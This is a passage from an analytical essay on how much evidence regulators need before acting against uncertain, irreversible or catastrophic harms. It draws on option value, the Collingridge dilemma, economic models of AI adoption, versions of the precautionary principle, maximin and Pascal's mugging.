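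Logging now can be the better choice even when quasi-option value is positive. If the immediate profit were 3 instead of 1, logging now would be worth 4 and would beat waiting, although the quasi-option value would still be 2. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to correct the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of preservation. But they agree with him that it is not a separate benefit to add to the others, because an analysis that properly allows for later learning already includes it, as the waiting formula does.

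Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, his advice to pay for an option against irreversible harm, is based on this reasoning. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) contrasts this policy of "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". He cites the judge Richard Posner's argument that modest early cuts in greenhouse gases would let governments stop or slow warming later at a lower cost.

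The principle depends on regulators being able to learn more about a harm. Fisher, quoted by Sunstein, lists three conditions for option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible. If regulators will never learn more, they gain nothing by keeping the choice open and must fall back on C/H. The argument is strongest when good evidence will come, but too late to prevent the harm unless regulators act first.

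Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get back an afternoon spent on tennis. Environmentalists usually use "irreversible" to mean a large and lasting change for the worse. Irreversibility in that sense makes a harm more serious, so a careful analyst will already have counted it in H, and lowering the evidential standard again because of it would count it twice. Option value gives irreversibility a separate role, because it concerns the choices people lose as well as the damage they suffer.

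Sunstein also describes a conception from environmental ethics. People who mourn an extinct species may mean that it was unique, and that no sum of money or other good is equivalent to it. This challenges measuring C and H in a common unit. But as Sunstein admits, it doesn't imply any particular policy, and it doesn't determine how much evidence of a threat to the species a regulator needs.

### The irreversible costs of regulation

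Regulation can be irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) gives the example of a power company that has to install equipment to clean its emissions and can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. This is a reason to wait, but the lasting damage that pollution would do in the meantime is a reason to act now. Pindyck calls the avoided damage a "sunk benefit". *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the same tension between polluting less in case the damage is permanent and investing less in case the equipment proves useless.

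According to Pindyck, Kolstad found that if regulation involves no sunk costs and the pollutant never disappears, then the faster society expects to learn, the less it should pollute at first. If some of the costs are sunk, faster learning can justify either more or less pollution at first. So the fact that a harm is irreversible is not enough to show that a regulator should act early.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the two forces almost balance. A policy costing $2 billion would end the emission of a pollutant that accumulates in the environment. The pollutant now does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, society will learn whether the damage has risen to $30 or fallen to $10, which are equally likely. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a discount rate of 4%, shows a gain of $0.5 billion from adopting the policy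 now. But waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage has risen gains $87 million more.

Pindyck then makes the damage last longer. If 1% of the pollutant breaks down each year, instead of the original 2%, acting now beats waiting by $162 million. He also makes the future more uncertain, so that the damage will be either $40 or nothing, with the average still $20. Waiting is then better by $506 million, or by $341 million if the pollutant lasts longer. Greater uncertainty favors waiting here, though people often treat it as a reason for caution. A regulator who waits will still adopt the policy if the damage turns out to be high. Waiting therefore saves money only if the damage turns out to be low, and the saving is larger the lower it is.

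His 1998 paper models a regulator who can act at any time while the damage per ton changes unpredictably. In this model, the regulator should wait until the damage is higher than an ordinary analysis would require. It must be twice as high as that level if the discount rate is 4%, the damage has no expected trend, and it typically changes by about 20% a year.

These results show that sunk costs can justify a long delay, but they don't apply directly to Case B. In the example with the ten-year wait, the news is certain to arrive and the policy still works then, so q is effectively 1. The pollution does more damage each year but never passes a point of no return. If a catastrophe could become unavoidable during the wait, the calculation would have to include the chance of missing the deadline. Pindyck saw little evidence that time would resolve the uncertainty over the social costs of global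 warming, acid rain or the extinction of species.

A regulator should also check whether a precaution creates an irreversible harm of its own. Sunstein notes that efforts to burn less fossil fuel may lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which carries lasting risks. After comparing the losses on both sides, he still concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify greater investment in cutting emissions.

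### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting can also make the measure itself more expensive. David Collingridge described this common form of the evidence dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are obvious, so much of society depends on the technology that changing it is slow, difficult and expensive.

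The waiting formula can include this by giving late action its own cost. Suppose that restricting the substance in Case B costs 10 now, but would cost 100 once manufacturers depended on it. At q = 0.9, the threshold for acting now falls from about 9% to about 5%. At q = 0.99, it falls from 50% to about 9%. The prospect of nearly certain evidence no longer justifies such a high threshold, because acting on that evidence later would cost ten times as much.

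Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, discusses a related problem, that an early choice of technical design can be hard to reverse. Military priorities shaped the early choice of nuclear reactors, and designs that might have been safer or more efficient fell behind. Similarly, by the time AI harms appear, companies may have developed one kind of system so far that they can't easily switch to a safer one. Gans suggests funding research on several designs while one of them dominates the market, so that regulators have an alternative.

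Early restrictions on a new technology also rest on poor forecasts and may block something useful, so Collingridge's dilemma does not prove that regulators should restrict every new technology early. Collingridge emphasized keeping technologies easy to correct. For instance, a regulator might require a manufacturer to keep an older production line working, which would cost less than a ban and give the regulator more time to act.

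### Learning before use and learning from use

So far q has been fixed, but regulators can influence it. How they should do so depends on where the evidence comes from, which is why two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite conclusions. Both models are about how quickly society should adopt a new technology, so the precaution is to hold it back, and adopting it corresponds to leaving the substance in Case B on the market.

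Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries already using the technology will be unable to give it up. They compare this to schools that can't get rid of AI language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm students' learning. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. The best policy is to begin with the industries where the damage would be smallest and expand as confidence grows.

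In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance would have fallen to about 8%. If a disaster happened, half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

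In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology spreads more slowly, partly because it does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to present output, so a short delay sacrifices comparatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than the output, this result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption. They present the model as a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting its conclusions.

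The crucial assumption is that society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which harms are discovered only through use. In his model, the chance of detecting a real harm during the first period equals the share of the technology that society has adopted, so society learns nothing if nobody uses it.

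Suppose that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that the harm, if real, would be 4 in each. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether the harm is real, and that society can then withdraw the technology. If the two periods count equally, adopting it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 40%. At 30%, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but has a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second.

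Gans's conclusion is less clear when adoption is irreversible. With the same numbers, a society that could not learn would adopt all of the technology at a 20% probability of harm and none at 26%. If it can learn by use, it should at first adopt about two-thirds at 20% and a little under half at 26%. Learning by use therefore makes an optimist more cautious and may make a pessimist more willing to experiment. If society can learn in the laboratory, the optimist should still delay, but the pessimist no longer has a reason to start adopting.

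The disagreement is therefore mainly about a factual question, whether gathering the evidence requires use and, if so, how much. Fisher and Hanemann asked the same question in 1985, after Freeman and others had pointed out that developing a wilderness might itself provide information. They wrote that an oil company has to drill to find out whether a field contains enough oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of plants in a forest without cutting it down. They thought that uncertainty about environmental harm could usually be reduced without development, which supports the case for delay.

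If a harm can be discovered only through use, a little use may be enough. Suppose a product injures one user in 1,000 within weeks. A trial with 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of producing at least one injury, and the regulator would learn little more about whether the harm exists if the product were sold to millions. (Showing that the product caused the injury might take a larger trial with a comparison group.) In Gans's model, by contrast, adopting 1% of the technology gives only a 1% chance of detecting the harm. Gans himself, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommended small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while the damage could still be limited. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator either release an AI system at once or first test it in a restricted setting and use the results to decide whether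 to release or withdraw it.

Small trials can miss harms that appear only at scale. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) build a model in which people learn both from the passage of time and from greater use. Some side effects may become visible only after a technology has been widely used for long enough, so neither a long, small trial nor a rapid release would reveal them.

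Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit on how fast a company can expand a technology, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. They assume that expansion is irreversible, and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. A company that chooses to stay below the limit must therefore have a reason for caution, and the public also benefits from that caution. Of all the policies in the model, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn. The regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful to set the limit.

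Slower adoption can also allow time to develop protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a technology that researchers may make safer over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies the pace of AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A delay is worthwhile if that research works, even if nobody learns anything new about the danger. Otherwise, society goes without the technology's benefits for longer and is no safer afterwards.

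In Case B, a harm that takes 50 years to develop would not appear any sooner if more of the substance were sold. Higher sales would only increase the amount in the soil and water when the harm came. A five-year ban would not reveal the harm directly either, but the regulator could still learn in time from laboratory tests, measurements of how the substance accumulates, or similar substances with a longer history. All of these are evidence about the mechanism, so q depends on how much scientists can establish about the mechanism before anyone is hurt.

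## The precautionary principle and the test of plausibility

When scientists can explain how a harm would come about but nobody has yet suffered it, people who favour early action usually appeal to the precautionary principle. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the principle by 2003. The versions differ so much that a regulator first has to choose one, and only some of them support requiring stronger evidence for short-term harms than for long-term ones.

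### Harm, evidence and action

The philosopher Neil Manson argues that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts, and Turner and Hartzell (2004) build on his analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The harm condition sets how bad the possible effect must be, the knowledge condition sets how good the evidence must be that the activity would cause it, and the remedy sets what should then happen, from more research to a complete ban. The knowledge condition is the evidential standard, so a version supports an unequal standard only if it accepts weaker evidence for graver harms.

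The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle are Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, and the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three parts of the principle as adjustable. According to Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, one version Steel favours requires only a scientifically plausible mechanism for a catastrophe.

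| | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of "full scientific certainty" may be enough | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes and effects are not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Steel's version | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |
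| Unequal standard, long-term half | Grave long-term harm | A plausible scenario | The regulator may act |

The Rio Declaration rules out citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay precautions. As Turner and Hartzell observe, people who take no precautions still comply with it as long as they don't use scientific uncertainty to justify themselves. The declaration also leaves open how much evidence short of full certainty is enough, so it permits different standards for different harms without requiring them. One government could require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for every harm, while another could accept a plausible scenario for irreversible damage and require strong evidence for everything else.

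The Wingspread Statement applies to any harm to health or the environment, however small. It would reduce the evidence required for short-term harms as well as long-term ones, which contradicts the unequal standard's requirement of strong evidence for short-term harms. Separately, it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Steel's version comes closest to the unequal standard, because it accepts modest evidence when the harm is very grave. But neither it nor the two declarations refer to when the harm would occur. They can therefore support the features version of the proposal, in which the evidence required depends on properties such as the harm's size and irreversibility, but not the horizon version, in which it depends on timing.

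### The dilemma objection

Critics argue that the precautionary principle is trivial if interpreted weakly and self-defeating if interpreted strongly. Steel calls this the dilemma objection.

On the weak reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction against a serious threat. Hardly anyone would deny this, and Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard not to see the Rio version as a truism. Its supporters can reply that officials have often acted as if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose dangers people disregarded while there was no proof that it caused lung disease.

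Steel turns the weak reading into a rule for choosing other rules, under which regulators should avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Manson's review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that this is meant to rule out relying only on cost-benefit analysis, which justifies a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Steel's version is no longer trivial, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough.

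Under the strong reading of the precautionary principle, regulators must act against any serious and scientifically plausible hazard. Sunstein objects that this rule forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every option creates some risk to health or the environment. For example, genetically modified crops might damage the environment in the long run, but giving them up might leave more people hungry. A regulator who must avoid both dangers can neither approve the crops nor ban them.

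Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they assume that nature is safer than technology. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about dangers that don't, such as heat waves. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability, and they forget that regulation has side effects.

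This explains why people miss the risks of a precaution, but those risks may be much smaller than the risk it prevents. In Case B, the regulator can compare a certain cost of 10 with a possible loss of 1,000. Paralysis arises only under a rule that reacts to any risk, regardless of its size or probability.

### Steel's reply

Steel first rejects some easier answers. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests applying the principle only to the danger that matters in a given context. A surgeon who prescribes an antibiotic before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, so the spread of resistant bacteria would not count. Steel sees no justification for ignoring resistance when deciding on the best medical practice. Other philosophers argue that the duty to avoid doing harm outweighs the duty to do good. But issuing a regulation is itself an action, so this would give extra weight to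 the harm the regulation does.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass this test, regulators should prefer the less costly.

In Case B, the substance could cause a catastrophe through a plausible mechanism, so Steel's version recommends restricting it. The restriction passes the consistency test if its only drawback is the cost of 10, which is not catastrophic. If a filter costing 4 would keep the substance out of soil and water equally well, the efficiency requirement favours the filter.

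Suppose the substance also protects stored grain from a fungus, and restricting it could cause a famine through an equally plausible mechanism. The same version of the principle then supports both imposing and rejecting the restriction, so the regulator can't use it. A version with a stricter knowledge condition might still work. If laboratory tests support the danger from the substance, but the mechanism for famine has only been proposed, the regulator could require test results on both sides and restrict the substance. If the evidence is equally good on both sides, no version will consistently justify the restriction, and the regulator has to find another measure, such as phasing out the substance as farmers adopt tested substitutes.

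The horizon version of the unequal standard fails this test. The harms of regulation often come soon, when prices rise or a useful product disappears. Under the horizon version, a famine that the restriction would cause next year would count only if the evidence for it were strong, while damage from the substance in 50 years would count if the scenario were plausible. The features version can pass, because it sets the same low standard of evidence for any catastrophe, whichever choice would cause it.

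Consistency is a rough test, however, because it ignores how likely each disaster is. Suppose the famine would also be a loss of 1,000, and that restricting the substance causes it with probability r. The expected loss is 10 + 1,000r with the restriction and 1,000p without it, so the regulator should act if:

p > 0.01 + r

If p is 5% and r is 2%, the restriction is worthwhile, even though the two plausible mechanisms would cancel out under Steel's version. A regulator with even rough estimates of the two probabilities should use them.

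In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article, Manson complains that Steel never defines a catastrophe. Steel counts severe harm to many millions of people from climate change as one, but not an effective carbon tax, which he estimates would reduce global output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. Manson does not dispute either example, but he sees no clear way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This matters for the unequal standard because each side will want to call the danger it fears a catastrophe so that it needs less evidence.

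Manson also suspects that Steel counts the same harm two or three times. Scientists would lean towards finding harm, governments would choose a precautionary approach to regulation, and regulators would then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' findings. If a toxicologist in Case B doubles an estimate of p to be safe and the regulator compares the result with the 1% threshold, the regulator will act when the original estimate is only 0.5%.

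### Maximin

Some philosophers interpret the precautionary principle as the maximin rule from decision theory, under which the right choice is the option with the least bad worst outcome, and no probabilities are needed. In Case B, restricting the substance leads to a loss of 10 whatever happens, while leaving it alone could lead to a loss of 1,000, so maximin favours the restriction. But it also favours removing the feature in Case A, where the worst outcome is a loss of 10 if the feature is removed and 20 if it is kept. A bare possibility of harm is enough to justify action in both cases, so maximin does not support an unequal standard.

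Maximin can also lead to extreme choices. A regulator following it would still restrict the substance in Case B even if the restriction caused a loss of 999. If the restriction could cause a famine with a loss of 1,000, its worst outcome would be a loss of 1,010, and the regulator would leave the substance unrestricted however unlikely the famine was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options, one yielding 7 or 6 and the other yielding 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. Yet if the more favourable outcome is 99% likely, the options are worth 6.99 and 14.9 on average.

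Under a rival rule, minimax regret, people choose the option with the smallest worst possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. The rule favours the restriction in Case B, where a missed harm is far worse than a false alarm, and is indifferent in Case A, where the two errors are equally bad. It distinguishes the two cases, but only by comparing the errors as if the harm had a 50% probability.

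Hansson shows with the example of a dying lake that maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Adding iron acetate may save the lake but will harm animals that drink from it. Suppose the death of the lake is a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals a loss of 5. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die anyway. Treating the lake could lead to a loss of 17, while doing nothing could lead to a loss of at most 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because wrongly treating the lake adds 5 to the loss, while wrongly doing nothing adds 7. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, but the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as an interpretation of the principle.

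The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin but limits when people may use it. Drawing on John Rawls, he sets four conditions:

- People have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Case A fails these conditions because people recover from the harm and the regulator can soon learn how likely it is. Case B may meet them if the mechanism is credible and society can easily bear a cost of 10. Gardiner's rule therefore makes the standard of evidence vary with the features of the harm, much as Shue's argument about climate change does.

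Steel argues that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Many decision rules would favour a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so their agreement gives little guidance in harder cases. If the restriction in Case B cost 300, for instance, people would care a great deal about avoiding that cost, so Gardiner's rule would no longer apply and the regulator would need another way to decide.

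Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, from his 2006 article on irreversible and catastrophic risks, covers more cases. Where regulators can estimate probabilities, he wants them to weigh catastrophic risks at their full expected value, because people sometimes underestimate losses of that size. Where they can't, he allows something closer to maximin, which means eliminating the worst plausible scenario. He would still have them consider the costs and new risks of doing so. In Case B, the first approach gives the familiar 1% threshold, while the second still depends on which scenarios are plausible.

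### Peterson's incoherence result

Peterson (2006) claims to prove in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, meaning any outcomes bad enough to trigger it. He begins with a weak rule that he thinks every supporter must accept. Suppose two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither probability is negligible. If one action is sufficiently more likely to have such an outcome, people should prefer the other.

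Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the three conditions that Peterson adds:

- **Dominance:** if one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
- **Total order:** people can rank all the actions consistently, so that if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- **Archimedean condition:** a better chance of a good outcome can exactly offset some non-negligible increase in the chance of a fatal one.

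Peterson shows that nobody can satisfy all four requirements. The main conflict is between the precautionary rule and the Archimedean condition. A policy might noticeably increase the risk of a disaster but greatly improve the chance of curing a common disease. The precautionary rule rejects such a policy however large the medical benefit. The Archimedean condition implies that in some such case the benefit would make up for the added risk.

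Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its premises, above all the Archimedean condition. He thinks the point of the precautionary principle, as Peterson describes it, is that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh. People who believe that will reject the Archimedean condition from the start. He also thinks it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against a loss of lives in another.

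Boyer-Kassem also objects that the proof assumes people know all the possible outcomes, although supporters of the principle often want to apply it when they don't. His other objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal possibility for each action. He imagines a repair team that must fix a leak in a nuclear plant. Suppose one method kills the team in only one situation, which has a probability of 10%, and another kills it in any of eight situations, which each have a probability of about 5%. The rule recommends the second method, although the team is about four times as likely to die. Stefánsson replies that the eight situations have the same results and should count as one, in which case the rule gives the right answer.

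Stefánsson also weakens the Archimedean condition, so that the benefit must at least offset the added risk instead of offsetting it exactly. This avoids Steel's objection that people with only rough grades of evidence and harm can't identify an exact balance. Together with a technical assumption, the weaker condition still makes it impossible to follow Peterson's rule and rank the options consistently. Stewart's proof in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) assumes even less, requiring only one pair of options in which a person may accept a sufficiently greater risk of catastrophe. It works even if some probabilities and outcomes can't be compared.

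The remaining question is whether any benefit can justify a noticeably greater risk of catastrophe. Peterson and Boyer-Kassem both maintained their positions in a later exchange (Peterson 2017, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*; Boyer-Kassem 2017, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*). Stefánsson considers an absolute refusal to make such trade-offs too implausible to discuss seriously. He notes that most people support research on artificial intelligence despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses.

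Peterson's result is a problem for regulators who want to give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe while still accepting some trade-offs. The action threshold avoids this problem because it gives a catastrophe great weight but allows large enough losses elsewhere to outweigh it.

Stewart proposes a rule for cases in which the evidence leaves a range of probabilities open. The regulator first discards any option that is not best at some probability in the range, and then chooses the remaining option whose worst expected result is least bad. Suppose the evidence in Case B shows only that p is between 0.1% and 10%. Leaving the substance alone is best at 0.1% and restricting it is best at 10%, so both options remain. The expected loss could reach 100 without the restriction but is 10 with it, so the regulator restricts the substance. If the range were 0.1% to 0.5%, the regulator would discard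 the restriction at the first step.

In a choice between these two options, Stewart's rule means acting whenever the evidence leaves open a probability above p*. (Steel and Paul Bartha reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first. Stefánsson argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that any model of that kind must have one of three problems, including circular choices and paralysis.) The rule makes the unequal standard more exact, because a scenario in Case B would be plausible if nobody can rule out a probability above 1%. But if regulators know nothing about the probability, they cannot rule out any scenario, and the rule becomes maximin. They therefore need a way to exclude scenarios before they have good estimates.

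### What makes a scenario plausible

The philosopher David Resnik argues that people should take reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precedent, analogy, precision and simplicity. He also distinguishes plausible from probable, and accepts that people may find a threat plausible while thinking it almost impossible. If so, plausibility in his sense is not enough to show that p exceeds 1% in Case B.

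Four tests together make a more useful standard:

- **A stated mechanism.** Someone must describe each step from the activity to the harm precisely enough for others to check it. This also shows how much has to go wrong. If a harm requires five independent steps that are each 50% likely, its probability is about 3%. If each is 30% likely, it is about 0.2%.
- **Fit with accepted science.** No step may contradict well-established knowledge. This excludes impossible scenarios but leaves a huge number of unlikely ones.
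- **Precursors or analogues.** Scientists have observed an early step already happening, or a similar cause producing a similar effect. This takes measurements, which nobody can supply by imagination alone.
- **Survival of expert criticism.** People with the relevant knowledge, and preferably a motive to refute the scenario, have tried and failed. A scenario that nobody has examined has not passed this test.

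Turner and Hartzell warn that a demanding knowledge condition can defeat the purpose of the principle, because a rule for dealing with scientific uncertainty would then apply only once the uncertainty was gone. These four tests partly avoid the problem, since a scenario can pass all of them before anyone has been harmed, but they can't detect a danger nobody has thought of.

Some scenarios will do better on these tests than others, so regulators need grades of evidence between "plausible" and "proven". In 2003 Charles Weiss, a science policy scholar, published an eleven-level scale that matches grades of scientific certainty to standards of proof in American law. Some of its levels correspond roughly as follows.

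| Legal standard | Typical use in American law | Scientific judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Briefly stopping someone in the street | Possible |
| Probable cause | Making an arrest | Plausible, with some support |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Deciding a dispute over money | More likely than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Confining someone to a mental hospital | Largely proven |
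| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Convicting someone of a crime | Rigorously proven |

The scale lets scientists report how good the evidence is without deciding what a regulator should do. The unequal standard would require something like clear and convincing evidence for short-term harms and reasonable suspicion or probable cause for grave long-term ones. But the levels do not reflect how much is at stake. In Case B, a 1% probability is enough to justify action, though most people would not call that a reasonable suspicion.

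### Fixed cut-offs

Many authors would add a de minimis threshold, a probability or level of evidence below which regulators disregard a risk. Boyer-Kassem notes that regulatory agencies use such thresholds, and that without one the principle might apply to every far-fetched outcome and become paralysing.

Steel objects that a fixed threshold does not prevent the principle from contradicting itself. If a plausible mechanism for disaster is enough to meet the threshold, and both the substance in Case B and the restriction have one, the regulator must act against both. Raising the threshold would remove some contradictions, but it would also exclude dangers that deserve precaution.

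A fixed probability threshold also ignores how bad the harm would be. Disregarding every risk below 0.1% would make no difference in Case B, where regulators should act only above 1%. But if the harm were 100,000 instead of 1,000, they should act above 0.01%, and the threshold would make them wrongly ignore risks between 0.01% and 0.1%.

Small risks can also add up. Stefánsson shows that ignoring catastrophic risks below a threshold can make it impossible to assess policies or products one at a time. If 100 products each carried an independent 0.05% risk of catastrophe, a regulator with a 0.1% threshold would clear all of them, although the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%.

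Steel sets no fixed evidential standard and instead chooses the knowledge condition to suit each case. As Boyer points out, regulators therefore get no ready-made decision rule and still have to make value judgments. Boyer also notes that Steel's historical defence of precaution, based on harmful delays in environmental policy, by itself supports only the version that requires a plausible mechanism for a catastrophe.

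A cut-off can still help regulators choose which scenarios to investigate, since no agency can investigate them all. It should apply equally to harms from the activity and harms from the regulation. For scenarios that pass, C/(eH) is a better guide than the cut-off to whether the regulator should act.

### Three scenarios

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, and they described every step. CFCs barely react in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and then returns to its original state through a second reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

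The mechanism fitted accepted chemistry, and there were precursors and an analogue. James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and other chemists had described a similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides. The scenario therefore passed three tests in 1974, though the fourth, expert criticism, had barely begun. Nobody had observed the chlorine cycle in the stratosphere or measured any loss of ozone due to CFCs. The evidence was far from strong, but CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so waiting to observe the damage would have meant accepting much more of it.

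The 1974 account was also incomplete. The severe ozone loss that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985 depended partly on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which Molina and Rowland had not included. A scenario can therefore justify precaution even if it is wrong about where and how fast the harm will appear. A test of plausibility would not have helped before 1974, because nobody had proposed the scenario. The policy researchers Andrew Stirling and David Gee, whom Boyer-Kassem cites, class ozone depletion as an example of such ignorance. A regulator at the time could still have noticed that CFCs were accumulating and asked where they would end up.

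An alien invasion is a much weaker case. The proposed mechanism is that radio broadcasts will reveal our position to a hostile civilisation, which will then travel here and attack. No known law of physics rules this out, so it may count as a plausible scenario under the unequal standard. But scientists have never detected another civilisation, so there are no precursors and no observations with which to test the scenario, and the history of conquest on Earth is a poor analogue. It is also hard to name a useful measure, because defences against a civilisation capable of crossing interstellar space would probably fail, which makes e very small and the action threshold very high. Shue requires that scientists observe the conditions for a harm building up. This would exclude an alien invasion, so the unequal standard needs a similar requirement.

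Regulators should apply the same tests to claims that the regulation itself would cause a disaster. In 1974 a critic might have argued that restricting CFCs would spoil food and medicines by taking away refrigerators. This argument would have failed at the first step if the proposal was to ban spray cans, because that would not affect refrigerators. It would have deserved more attention if the proposal was to ban every use of CFCs immediately.

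Other precautions carry more credible dangers. Stefánsson discusses solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way and have reduced rainfall in some regions, so the risk of drought has a mechanism and a natural precedent. Because the technology is new, Stefánsson's imaginary policymaker also worries about unforeseen harms, but might still judge that reducing the risk of climate catastrophe outweighs them. A regulator who accepted a plausible scenario as grounds for using geoengineering would also have to accept the drought scenario as grounds for holding back, and then compare the two risks.

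## Very small probabilities of very large harms

The action threshold, p* = C/(eH), falls towards zero as the harm grows. In Case B it is 1%, but it drops to 1 in 100 million if someone claims the harm would be a billion instead of 1,000. As long as the measure would work and the probability is above zero, a large enough harm will justify the cost. People who want a regulator to act can therefore describe a worse disaster instead of finding better evidence.

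### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay many times the amount the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

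Pascal's first answer would have protected him if the probability he assigned to the promises had fallen as fast as they grew, but Yudkowsky worries that it might not. Common formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its description, but a short description can specify an enormous number. In one mathematical notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, yet the extra arrow makes the claim only slightly less probable.

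Philosophers call the view the mugger exploits "fanaticism". *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the guarantee. The equivalent for harms is that, for any cost and any probability above zero, some disaster is bad enough to justify bearing that cost to avoid it.

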